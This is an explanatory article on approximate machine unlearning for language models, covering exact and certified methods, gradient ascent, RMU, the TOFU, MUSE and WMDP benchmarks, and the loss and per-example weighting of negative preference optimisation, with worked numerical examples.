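# Approximate machine unlearning: negative preference optimisation, the knowledge it leaves behind, and its use as a probe of language models

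## Deleting data from trained models: the problem and its terms, 2015 to 2022

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained machine-learning model behave as if it had never seen some of its training data. The obvious way is to retrain the model without that data. But training a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, costs too much to repeat for every deletion request, so researchers look for ways to change the existing model. Most of these methods come with no guarantee that the data's influence is gone, and they are called approximate unlearning. The best-known one for language models is negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Negative Preference Optimization*.

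Privacy law was the first motive for unlearning. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have companies erase their personal data. Machine-learning researchers often take this right to cover models trained on the data, but *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that this reading is still open to debate. Copyright became another motive once language models were found to have memorised passages from books. A third was removing hazardous knowledge, such as knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, sorts the motives into revoking access to data and correcting a model. Someone who revokes access may want proof that the data has gone, while a developer who wants a less dangerous model can accept a method that does well in tests.

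Researchers also delete data from models to find out what depended on it. Suppose a model answers a question about a drug's side effects, and researchers want to know whether the answer came from a particular set of medical articles. They can delete the influence of those articles and ask again. If the model no longer gives that answer, it was probably relying on them. This inference is only as reliable as the deletion. The articles will seem more important than they were if the deletion also damages related knowledge, and less important if it leaves much of their content behind.

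### How one example gets into a model

A language model takes the text so far and computes a score for every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model is given "Who discovered polonium?" and assigns "Marie" a probability of 0.8, then assigns "Curie" 0.9 after "Marie", the answer "Marie Curie" has a probability of 0.72.

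Training raises such probabilities. The training loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right text. Here it is about 0.33, and it would be 4.6 if the model gave the answer a probability of one in a hundred. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are adjustable numbers. A large model has billions of them. The gradient of the loss for each weight is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. A gradient step moves each weight in the opposite direction by a small amount, equal to its gradient times a constant called the learning rate. Training consists of a very large number of these steps, each using a small random batch of examples.

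One training step on the polonium example changes a great many weights slightly, and no single weight holds the fact. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) explain in *Machine Unlearning* why the step can't simply be reversed later. Each update starts from the weights produced by all the earlier updates, so an example from early in training slightly alters every update after it. The order of the batches is random, and training can end at any of many settings of the weights that fit the data about equally well, so there is no single set of weights the model "would have had" without the example. In language data, the same fact can also appear in many documents. Liu gives the example of the statement that Biden is the US president, which appears in news articles, books and text messages, so deleting one document, even perfectly, would not remove the fact from the model.

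### The retrained model as the standard

The forget set contains the examples whose influence someone wants to delete. The retain set contains the examples on which the model should keep behaving as before; in the simplest case, it is all the rest of the training data. The retrained model is the model that would result from training from the same starting point without the forget set. It is the usual standard for successful unlearning, although researchers have come to dispute how much a match with it proves. Work on approximate methods also uses a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before unlearning.

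Exact unlearning means matching the retrained model completely. Because training is random, Bourtoule and colleagues define this match in terms of distributions. Training on everything and then unlearning must yield each possible model with the same probability as training without the forget set, so two models with different weights can both be correct results. Approximate unlearning requires only that the altered model resemble the retrained one. With language models, even this resemblance is often impossible to check because, as Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, full retraining is generally infeasible and outside auditors cannot access proprietary training data.

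The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a common measure of how far two models' predictions differ. It is the average logarithm of the ratio of the first model's probability to the second's, weighted by the first model's probabilities, and it is zero when the two models agree. If the first model gives "Curie" a probability of 0.9 and all other answers together 0.1, and the second gives 0.5 to each, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. The order of the models matters, since swapping them gives about 0.51.

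### Exact methods: counts and shards

Cao and Yang named the field in 2015 in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. Their method suits learning algorithms that use the training data only through sums. A naive Bayes spam filter is the easy case because it stores only counts, such as the number of spam messages that contain the word "prize". If 300 out of 1,000 spam messages contain it, the filter can forget one of those 300 by subtracting one from both counts. This leaves 299 out of 999, and the filter is identical to one retrained without that message.

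Cao and Yang tried this on a re-implementation of Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript. Retraining took more than a day, while unlearning took less than a second. They also measured what they called completeness, the share of test inputs on which the unlearned and retrained systems agree, even if both are wrong. Completeness was 100% for three of their four systems and 99.4% for the fourth, a spam filter for social networks.

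Neural networks fit the scheme badly because, although gradient descent uses sums over the data, each sum depends on the current weights and therefore on every sum before it. For such algorithms, Cao and Yang proposed subtracting the forgotten example, starting from the old solution and training until the model converged again. For a detector of malicious PDF files, whose training can converge to only one solution, this took 2.4 rounds on average, compared with 42 for retraining. Bourtoule and colleagues object that the approach does not carry over to deep networks, where training takes so many steps that the result can end up arbitrarily far from the retrained model.

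SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training organises the data beforehand so that deleting an example later takes less computation. It splits the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. To forget an example, one retrains only the model whose shard contained it. Each shard is divided into slices that are added to the training in turn, and a copy of the weights is saved before each new slice. Retraining can then start from the last copy that predates the example. Nobody has to test afterwards whether the forgetting worked, because the example was not used to train the new weights.

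The savings were smaller than the idea suggests. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues handled eight deletion requests on a data set of shopping records 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. Eight requests scattered at random affect six or seven of the 20 shards, which removes most of the advantage. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the speed-up for 39 requests was only 1.36 times. Accuracy (whether the true label was among the model's top five predictions) fell by 19.45 points, because each model had seen too little data to learn a hard task well. Starting each shard's model from an already trained one cut that loss to about two points.

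SISA is nearly unusable for language models because their abilities come from training one large network on as much text as possible, while SISA trains separate networks on parts of the data. It also can't be applied to a model that has already been trained in the ordinary way. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, judge it rarely practical for modern language models, given the special training pipeline and the storage it needs. According to Qiu and colleagues, researchers have mostly confined it to the later stage in which a general model learns a particular task. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) also separates sources in advance, but within a single network that has a shared backbone and a pool of extra neurons that switch on only for particular sources. Information specific to a source tends to collect in that source's neurons, and switching them off deletes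 it. The design scaled to about six million separately deletable Wikipedia articles and matched an ordinary network on general benchmarks, but it doesn't help with models that already exist.

### Certified removal and the Hessian

Certified removal, which dates from 2019, gives up an exact match with retraining in exchange for speed. It corrects the trained model's weights in one calculated step, with a proof that the result is statistically close to retraining. In its basic form, the guarantee covers any set of possible models. The probability that removal produces a model in that set is within a factor of e^ε of the probability that retraining does, where ε is a small number that the designer picks. At ε = 0.1, the two probabilities can differ by a factor of at most about 1.1.

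The step comes from Newton's method for finding a minimum. At the end of training the loss on the full data set is as low as it will go, so the pull of the forget set on the weights exactly balances the pull of the retain set. Take away the forget set and the balance is gone. The new minimum then lies at approximately

new weights = old weights + H⁻¹g

where g is the gradient of the forget set's loss at the old weights, and H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives of the retain set's loss, which describes how the slope changes as the weights move. A model with a single weight is enough to see it work. Let the model fit the numbers 2, 4 and 9 by minimising half the sum of the squared distances; the best weight is their mean, 5. To forget the 9, compute g = 5 − 9 = −4. H is 2, because two numbers remain. The new weight is 5 − 4/2 = 3, which is the mean of 2 and 4.

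The step lands exactly there because that loss is quadratic. With other losses it misses slightly, and certified removal uses random noise to hide the remaining trace. Bourtoule and colleagues accept that this works for simple models such as linear regression. They note that for non-linear models, its designers had to use either a network pretrained on public data and not covered by the guarantee, or one trained with privacy protections from the start.

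The Hessian is too large to use at the scale of a language model. It has an entry for every pair of weights, so its size grows with the square of the number of weights (*The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma*, 2026). A model with 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards, would have a Hessian with 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries. Storing them at two bytes each would take nearly 100 million terabytes, and the formula also requires the matrix's inverse. Zhang and colleagues reject the whole family of methods for language models for this reason. Even with unlimited storage, the proof would not apply, because it assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that the model has reached it. Large neural networks meet neither condition.

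The crudest approximation of the Hessian keeps only the diagonal and so ignores every interaction between weights. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) use an approximation that captures many of those interactions, and take a few Newton-like steps that increase the loss on the forget set. They limit the damage by measuring the KL divergence from the original model on the retain set. The method did well on the standard benchmarks, and on one of them it came close to the outputs of a retrained model. McKinney and colleagues acknowledge that it has no formal guarantee.

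### Suppression and removal

Most work on large models therefore uses fine-tuning, which trains the finished model a little further, for instance to raise its loss on the forget set. This training acts on the model's outputs, so the model can stop producing a fact that its weights still encode. This is called suppression, as distinct from removal, which takes the knowledge out of the weights.

Bogen and colleagues argue that researchers and policymakers keep confusing the two aims, and that neither one delivers the other. Their argument that suppression falls short of removal is the more familiar half. The converse is less obvious: a model retrained without a certain phone number might still generate it, because it has learned from other numbers what phone numbers look like. (By removal they mean deleting the effect of particular training data, which is narrower than deleting a piece of knowledge,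 and the phone number shows why the difference matters.)

Telling suppression from removal requires looking inside the network at its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read some fact from these activations. For example, a researcher could record a middle layer's activations while the model reads the names of a thousand cities, then fit a weighted sum that separates European cities from the rest. If the sum also works for cities left out of the fitting, the layer carries information about the continent.

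The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's own final decoding step to a middle layer's activations, turning them into next-word predictions as if the network ended there. If a model answers "unknown" when asked for the capital of France, but the lens ranks "Paris" first at a middle layer, the model has probably retrieved the answer and then suppressed it.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, give a real case, using a tool that falls between these two. At each layer, they train a copy of the model's own decoder on part of the forget set and test it on the rest. They asked a model that had undergone NPO what year Elton John said Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for him and David Furnish. The news story in the forget set gave the year as 2005. The model answered 2004, but the decoder at layer 28, three layers before the last, produced 2005. One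 question is weak evidence, since a decoder trained on related stories might produce the right year by luck, but the pattern is consistent with suppression.

Their paper also proves that tests of the output alone cannot rule this out. Adding the same amount to every token's score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Suppose the year is encoded along some direction in the last layer's activations, and moving along this direction raises all the scores equally. The activations will then differ with the year, but the output will not. Reisizadeh and colleagues show that the hidden information can be arbitrarily large while the leak into the output is zero. The theorem shows only that such a state is possible, and experiments are needed to find out whether a given unlearning method leaves a model in it.

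Whether it is enough to suppress knowledge rather than remove it depends on why someone wanted it deleted. *SoK* (2025), an overview of unlearning for language models, treats suppression as the pragmatic choice, because true removal often means modifying all the weights and may make the model less useful. A novelist who objects to a chatbot reciting her book may be content with suppression, at least as long as nobody else can access the weights. Suppression is a bigger problem for an experimenter who deletes a fact to see which answers depended on it. The model may stop stating the fact but still use it to work out other answers, and the experiment will then wrongly show that nothing depended on it.

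## Gradient ascent on language models and the first benchmarks, 2022 to 2024

The simplest fine-tuning method for unlearning reverses the sign of the training step on the forget set:

new weights = old weights + learning rate × gradient of the loss

Each step of gradient ascent makes the text in the forget set a little less likely. This is the same as ordinary gradient descent with the sign of the loss flipped, so that training minimises the average log probability that the model gives to the forget set's answers.

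Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, tried gradient ascent on GPT-Neo, a family of open models with up to 2.7 billion weights. They chose 200-token passages that were easy to extract from models trained on the same data. They counted a passage as forgotten once two measures, memorisation accuracy and extraction likelihood, both fell below their average on text the model had never seen. Memorisation accuracy is the share of tokens for which the model's top guess, given all the preceding tokens, is right. To measure extraction likelihood, they prompted the model with beginnings of the passage of different lengths and checked how many ten-token runs in its continuation also occurred in the real one.

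Forgetting 32 passages reduced the largest model's memorisation accuracy from 93.4% to 31.0% and its extraction likelihood from 70.4% to 1.6%. Its average accuracy on nine general benchmarks barely changed, from 52.3% to 51.9%. The smallest model, with 125 million weights, lost 3.5 points on those benchmarks, and its score on dialogue tasks fell from 9.4 to 2.6. Forgetting 128 passages at once damaged models of every size, but forgetting them in four successive groups of 32 did almost no harm. The damage also depended on the kind of text. Forgetting eight emails from the Enron corpus lowered the 1.3-billion-weight model's score by 0.4 points, while forgetting eight patent backgrounds lowered it by 4.5.

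Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, say that gradient ascent "reverts" gradient descent. This is only loosely true, because each original step depended on the weights at that time. Ascent also has no natural stopping point. In the one-weight model fitted to 2, 4 and 9, forgetting the 9 should move the weight from 5 to 3. Ascent on the 9 with a learning rate of 0.1 moves it to 4.6, 4.16, 3.68, 3.14 and 2.56. The fifth step overshoots 3, and the steps keep getting larger.

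Yao and colleagues wanted a model to stop giving harmful answers, not to match the retrained model, and they accepted nonsense in reply to a harmful question. On OPT-1.3B, a small open model, the loss on the harmful answers passed 60 after about 200 batches, which corresponds to a probability of around 10⁻²⁶. The model still gave harmful answers, presumably because it had other harmful answers available. It stopped only after about 1,000 batches, when it replied with blank space. By then it had also lost much of its ability to answer ordinary questions. When they asked which language all people in Europe speak, it printed "Answer:" over and over.

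### Catastrophic collapse

Zhang and colleagues call this rapid loss of general ability catastrophic collapse, and they trace it to the size of the gradient. Their example is a classifier that computes a score for each class by multiplying the input x by that class's weights, and then applies softmax. If p is the probability of the class to be forgotten, the gradient of log p with respect to that class's weights is

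(1 − p)x

Suppose x is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. One step of ascent lowers the weight, and so the score, by 0.001 when p is 0.99 and by 0.05 when p is 0.5. Once p is close to zero, the step is almost 0.1 and stays that size for as long as training continues. Another thousand steps will then lower the score by about 100, even though the probability can barely fall any further.

Gradient ascent is slowest on the answers to which the model assigns the highest probability and fastest on those it has already stopped giving. In a mixed forget set, the answers removed early therefore keep changing the weights while the model still gives the others. This does less harm in a classifier, which has separate weights for each class, than in a language model, which uses the same weights for nearly everything it writes. In a language model, continued ascent on one author's biography also damages unrelated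 text.

When Zhang and colleagues used gradient ascent to make a model unlearn biographies of invented authors, its general performance soon dropped to zero. Forgetting improved briefly, then worsened too. They suspect that some divergence is unavoidable because unlearning has to undo an optimisation, but they think it need not be this fast. Jang and colleagues' stopping rule probably protected their larger models from this collapse by ending the ascent early.

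### Terms that hold the model in place

The obvious remedy is to keep training on the retain set during ascent. Gradient difference does this by minimising the retain set's loss minus the forget set's loss. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) used one random retain example for each forget example, so that the compute needed would grow only with the size of the forget set. Maini, Feng and colleagues found that methods with access to retain data did better than ascent alone.

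However, the retain loss doesn't make the retrained model the target. In the one-weight example, adding the losses on 2 and 4 makes the weight settle, but at −3 rather than the retrained value of 3, because the total still rewards distance from 9. If one averages the loss over the retain set, as Maini and colleagues do, the weight never settles. In practice the result depends on how heavily one weights each term and when one stops training.

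A KL penalty on the retain set constrains the model more tightly than the retain loss does. The retain loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually comes next, while the KL divergence compares the model's whole distribution over next tokens with the reference model's. After "The capital of France is", that comparison includes "Paris", "a", "located" and every other token. Yao and colleagues found that ordinary training on normal text did not preserve the model's abilities well, and that the KL penalty worked best. They also found that the normal text should have the same format as the forget set. If all the harmful examples are questions with answers and all the normal ones are passages from books, the model can learn to produce nonsense whenever it is given a question.

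These terms protect other text but don't specify what the model should say in place of the forgotten answer. Yao and colleagues therefore paired each harmful question with unrelated answers drawn at random from the normal data. On OPT-1.3B, ascent alone cut the rate of harmful answers from 47% to 1%, but the output was mostly repetition. With the random answers added, the rate was 6% and the text was varied again. Adding them did not bring this benefit on two larger models.

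Maini and colleagues also tried a method without gradient ascent, training the model to answer questions about the forgotten authors with one of 100 versions of "I don't know", alongside the usual retain loss. They call this preference optimisation, but the loss is ordinary training on the new answers. It has no runaway term, because training cannot raise the probability of an answer above one. However, it teaches the model to refuse, and Maini and colleagues ask how anyone could tell whether the information behind a refusal has gone.

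### Replacing Harry Potter

In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) aimed to replace the model's answers with those of a model never trained on the books. They had two objections to flipping the sign of the loss. First, most words in a novel have little to do with its plot. In "Hello. My name is Harry", for example, ascent on the last word mainly impairs the model's ability to use "my name is". Second, if the model names Ron and Hermione as Harry's best friends with near certainty, many steps against "Ron" will only make "Hermione" the top answer.

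Their method builds a new target for each token, in two ways. They first train a copy of the model further on the books, so that it leans even more towards Harry Potter. Words whose scores rise in this reinforced copy are likely to be specific to the books, and the method marks them down:

generic score = original score − 5 × (rise in score, if any)

Suppose the original model scores "Ron" at 10 and "her" at 6 as the next word, and the reinforced copy scores them at 12 and 6. The formula then lowers "Ron" to 0, so "her" becomes the target. This fails when the original model already scores a name so highly that more training barely changes the score. Eldan and Russinovich therefore had OpenAI's GPT-4 list about 1,500 expressions peculiar to the books, with neutral substitutes such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch" and "Jon" for "Harry". They ran the original model on the altered passages, corrected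 its predictions with the formula, and used the results as targets for the unaltered passages. Repeated names needed special handling because the model would otherwise learn to write that Harry introduced himself as Jon.

The final fine-tuning of Llama 2, a 7-billion-weight model from Meta, took about one GPU-hour, compared with 184,000 for the original training. On 300 prompts designed to draw out knowledge of the Harry Potter books, the model's familiarity score fell from 0.290 to 0.007. No score on seven general benchmarks fell by more than three percentage points. The fine-tuned model described Harry Potter as "a British actor, writer, and director", an answer that Yao and colleagues consider worse than no answer.

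Eldan and Russinovich found a few leaks. The model still named Hogwarts in a list of fictional schools and supplied "Mudblood" as the wizards' insult for people with non-magical parents. They released the model so that others could look for more. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that asking in Russian was enough to get the model to correctly identify Harry Potter as a character in J.K. Rowling's novels.

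### RMU: changing activations instead of answers

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, worked on the activations inside the network rather than on the probabilities of words. Their method in the conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark*, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), became the main alternative to output-based training. Its loss at a chosen layer is

‖h(forget text) − c·u‖² + α‖h(retain text) − h_ref(retain text)‖²

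Here h is the layer's activations in the model being trained, and h_ref is the same layer's activations in the reference model. The vector u is a random vector of length one, c sets how far to push the activations along it, and α sets the weight of the retain term. The squared double bars mean squared distance. If a layer had only two activations, u might be (0.6, 0.8). With c = 10, training would then push the activations for every token of hazardous text towards (6, 8). The later layers receive nearly the same meaningless input whatever the hazardous text is about, so they have little to use in producing an answer.

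Unlike the ascent loss, this loss has a minimum of zero, which it reaches when the activations match the target. The gradient is then also zero, so training does not push the activations any further.

The direction u is random, but it has to stay the same throughout unlearning. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) describes it as fixed before unlearning begins. In an experiment with a related method in *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), using one fixed random vector reduced accuracy on hazardous questions from 54.4% to 26.5%. Unlearning failed when the vector changed at every step, because successive updates pushed in different directions and cancelled out. The layer is chosen by trial and error. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) tunes the target layer, the layers to update and c separately.

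An earlier form of the method, contrastive unlearn tuning (CUT), pushed the model's activations in a direction meant to represent novice rather than expert knowledge. Li and colleagues found this direction by giving the model the sentences "You are a novice at" and "You are an expert at" some hazardous subject, then subtracting the expert activations from the novice ones.

### TOFU and the meaning of its p-value

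By early 2024 there were several unlearning methods but no common way to compare them. The Task of Fictitious Unlearning (TOFU) provided one. To build it, Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions with answers about each. They specified birthplaces, genres and parents' occupations themselves, because without these details GPT-4 kept producing authors born in 1975 whose books had "echoes" or "whispers" in the title. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 on all 200 authors. The tasks are to forget 2, 10 or 20 of them, which is 1%, 5% or 10% of the data.

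Since the facts enter the model only in fine-tuning, making the retrained model takes little compute and only requires fine-tuning the same starting model on the remaining authors. This setup is convenient, but it is also the benchmark's main limitation, because facts learned in a short fine-tuning run may be easier or harder to remove than facts learned from thousands of documents.

The basic measurement is the truth ratio. For each question, GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase of the right answer and five wrong answers in the same form. If an author writes historical fiction, for example, a wrong answer might say romance. The truth ratio is

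average probability of the wrong answers ÷ probability of the paraphrased right answer

with each probability adjusted for the answer's length. If the wrong answers average 0.1 and the right one has 0.4, the ratio is 0.25, and the model evidently favours the truth. A ratio near 1 means that it has no preference. The paraphrase matters because a model may lose the exact wording it trained on and keep the fact.

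Forget quality compares these ratios with the retrained model's. Maini and colleagues compute the ratio for every question in the forget set with both models, then apply a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the two collections. The test finds the cut-off at which the shares of ratios below it differ most. It calls this largest difference D. For n questions, their formula gives

p = 2e^(−nD²)

which is roughly the probability of a difference at least this large if both collections came from the same distribution. Forget quality is this p-value, and a value above 0.05 conventionally counts as success because the test can't tell the two models apart.

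If the task is to forget two authors, there are 40 questions. Suppose the gap between the models is largest at a truth ratio of 0.6, with 24 of the unlearned model's ratios and 16 of the retrained model's below that value. D is then 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and p is 2e^(−1.6), or 0.40, so the unlearning passes. If the task is to forget 20 authors, there are 400 questions, and the same proportions give 240 and 160. D is still 0.2, but p is 2e^(−16), about 0.0000002, so the unlearning fails. The models differ by as much as before, but the larger sample lets the test detect the difference. A p-value above 0.05 therefore doesn't show that there is no difference between the models, only that the test didn't find one.

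The test also compares the two collections of ratios as wholes, without matching them by question. It uses only output probabilities, so it can't distinguish suppressed knowledge from removed knowledge. Maini and colleagues point out that a model producing gibberish may pass too, since it can assign similarly tiny probabilities to right and wrong answers.

TOFU reports model utility alongside forget quality. It calculates utility from three measures, each applied to three sets of questions, about the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts. The measures are the probability of the right answer, the truth ratio (rescaled so that higher is better) and ROUGE-L recall, the share of the reference answer's words that the model's answer reproduces in order. Utility is the harmonic mean of the nine resulting scores, so a single very low score reduces it sharply. For example, eight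 scores of 0.9 and one of 0.01 have an ordinary average of 0.80 but a harmonic mean of 0.08.

None of the first four methods (ascent, gradient difference, ascent with a KL penalty, and "I don't know" training) scored well on both forget quality and utility. On the 1% task, no Llama 2 model reached a forget quality above 0.01. On the 5% task, some models reached high values, including some trained with ascent, but their utility was badly damaged. Some models wrote gibberish after only two passes through the data; one answer about an author's future plans ended in "running running running". Gradient difference did more damage to knowledge closer to the forget set, with the worst damage for the other invented authors, less for real authors and only slight damage for general facts.

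Newer methods soon surpassed these scores. In June 2024, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* reported a forget quality of 0.99 on the 1% task, and NPO also beat the original baselines that year. TOFU stayed in use, and *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the field's de facto testbed.

### MUSE and WMDP

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning on real text, namely BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. Its six criteria are divided between what the data's owner wants and what the company running the model wants. The owner wants the model not to recite the text, answer questions about it, or reveal that it was trained on it. The company wants the model to stay useful, cope with large deletions, and handle successive requests.

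Lee and colleagues test recitation by giving the model the start of a passage and comparing its continuation with the real one using ROUGE. They score knowledge by the model's answers to questions about the text, and utility by its answers to the same kind of questions about the retain set. They also measure how utility changes as the forget set grows and as unlearning requests follow one another.

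The privacy test pairs passages from the forget set with passages the model was never trained on, and measures the share of pairs in which the forget-set passage looks less familiar to the model. For a retrained model this should be about half. The privacy score is the percentage by which the unlearned model's share differs from the retrained model's. A strongly negative score means that the forget-set passages still look familiar. A strongly positive score means over-suppression, in which the model gives those passages a lower probability than a model that had never learned them would, so an attacker can recognise them.

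These are some of Lee and colleagues' results on the news articles, for a 7-billion-weight Llama 2:

| Model | Recitation | Knowledge | Privacy score | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 5.2 | 0 |
| Ascent with retain loss | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1 | 27.3 |
| Ascent with KL penalty | 27.4 | 50.2 | −96.1 | 44.8 |

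The retrained model didn't score zero on recitation or knowledge, because it could guess some phrases and answers. Gradient ascent alone scored zero on both, and on utility, because the model had collapsed. Its privacy score was still close to ideal, so a good privacy score alone is weak evidence of successful unlearning. Adding the retain loss brought knowledge close to the retrained model's level, but halved utility and made the forgotten articles conspicuously unfamiliar to the model. The KL penalty preserved more utility but left much of the knowledge in place.

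Utility also fell as the forget set grew from 0.8 to 3.3 million tokens, and tended to fall with each successive request. Jang and colleagues had found that forgetting in stages did almost no harm, but their 128 passages totalled only about 25,600 tokens, while each of Lee and colleagues' four requests covered about 800,000.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) tests the removal of hazardous knowledge without using a retrained model. Its conference version has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, each with four options, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. Publishing truly dangerous questions would defeat the purpose, so experts wrote questions on knowledge that leads up to the hazardous material, is closely related to it or forms a component of it. Successful unlearning lowers accuracy to about 25% without changing scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic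 knowledge. Methods may not train on the questions. For biology, Li and colleagues used research papers as the forget set, so a low score requires the forgetting to extend beyond the training text.

CUT, the forerunner of RMU, lowered the accuracy of Zephyr, a 7-billion-weight model, from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions and only from 58.5% to 57.0% on MMLU. Within MMLU, accuracy fell more on the neighbouring subjects of introductory virology and computer security. To check whether the public questions were a good proxy for hazardous knowledge, Li and colleagues used 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Accuracy on the two sets was similar both before and after unlearning.

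*Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) still uses both MUSE and WMDP. A WMDP score near 25% means that the model picks the right letter no more often than chance, but this would also happen if it had only lost the ability to answer multiple-choice questions. The MMLU score would reveal that loss only if it were general. If the model fails at multiple-choice questions only on hazardous subjects, both scores will look like successful forgetting, even if it could still explain the answers in its own words.

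## Negative preference optimisation, 2024

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) modifies the gradient-ascent loss so that each forget example affects the model's updates less as the model becomes less likely to produce it. Zhang and colleagues adapted it from preference training, where a chatbot learns which of two answers people prefer. Many of NPO's strengths and some of its weaknesses follow directly from the loss formula.

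### From a pair of answers to a single one

The established form of preference training was reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to write answers with a high predicted reward. If nothing held it back, the language model could drift towards strange text on which the reward model's predictions are wrong. Developers therefore subtract a penalty, so that training maximises

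average reward − β × KL divergence from the reference model

Here, the reference model is the language model before preference training, and β sets the penalty for moving away from it. A large β keeps the trained model close to the reference model.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the reward model. The language model that maximises this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

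reference probability × e^(reward/β)

If β is 0.1 and one answer's reward is 0.2 higher than another's, the odds between them shift in its favour by a factor of e², or about 7.4. Solving the formula for an answer's reward gives β log(p/p_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, where p and p_ref are the probabilities that the current model and the reference model give that answer. The prompt term is hard to compute, but it cancels out in the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt.

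That difference is all the method needs. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choice, the probability that people prefer one answer to another is σ(difference in reward), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Its loss for one pair is

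−log σ(β log r₊ − β log r₋)

where r₊ is the ratio p/p_ref for the preferred answer and r₋ is the same ratio for the rejected one. Each training step raises the first and lowers the second, and the step is larger when the model has moved towards the wrong answer. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. Gradient ascent has no such weighting either.

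A forget set contains only rejected answers, since nobody has said what the model should write instead. Zhang and colleagues therefore drop the preferred answer's term from the loss. With r now standing for the forget answer's ratio, this leaves

NPO loss = −(2/β) log σ(−β log r)

averaged over the forget set. Because −log σ(−z) equals log(1 + e^z), and e^(β log r) is r^β, the same loss is also

NPO loss = (2/β) log(1 + r^β)

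The factor 2/β only rescales the loss. Zhang and colleagues' choice of scale makes the first NPO step the same as a step of gradient ascent.

*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) points out that dropping the preferred answer's term from DPO is a heuristic. In DPO's theory, a term that depends only on the prompt cancels when two answers are compared, but not when there is only one. The resulting loss is equivalent to DPO with an imaginary preferred answer whose probability never changes, because r₊ is then 1 and its logarithm is 0. The case for NPO therefore rests on how its gradient behaves and on experiments, with little support from the theory of rewards.

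Dropping the term for preferred answers spares developers from writing replacement answers. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) identifies this as the difference from DPO. It also means that NPO doesn't determine which outputs become more likely as the forgotten answer becomes less likely. If a model forgets that an author's father was a baker, it may name another trade, refuse to answer or write nonsense.

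### The weight on each example

The gradient of the NPO loss is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight:

W = 2p^β / (p^β + p_ref^β)

Differentiating (2/β) log(1 + r^β) with respect to log r gives 2r^β/(1 + r^β), and multiplying top and bottom by p_ref^β gives W = 2p^β/(p^β + p_ref^β). At the start of unlearning, the model and the reference model are identical, so p equals p_ref and W is 1. As the answer becomes less likely, W falls towards zero.

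Suppose β is 0.1 and the answer has become a thousand times less likely. Then r^β is 0.001^0.1, or about 0.50, and W is 2 × 0.50/1.50, or about 0.67. If the answer's log-probability has fallen by 50 nats (the unit for differences in natural logarithms), r^β is e^(−5), or about 0.0067, and W is about 0.013. The table gives the weights for β = 0.1 and two other values.

| Fall in log probability | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | Gradient ascent |
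|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6.9 nats (1,000 times less likely) | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.002 | 1 |
| 20 nats | 0.90 | 0.24 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 |
| 50 nats | 0.76 | 0.013 | 4 × 10⁻²² | 1 |

Because p is the probability of the whole answer, a fall of 50 nats is spread across all its tokens. On average, each token becomes about 2.7 times less likely in a 50-token answer and about 22,000 times less likely in a five-token answer. The same β therefore stops the training after a much smaller fall per token on long answers than on short ones.

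The weight corrects the worst problem with gradient ascent, which keeps taking full-sized steps on answers the model has already stopped giving. Under NPO, those answers add almost nothing to the gradient, and most of it comes from answers the model still gives. W can also enlarge the steps. If training on the retain set makes a forget answer more likely than it was originally, W rises above 1, up to a maximum of 2.

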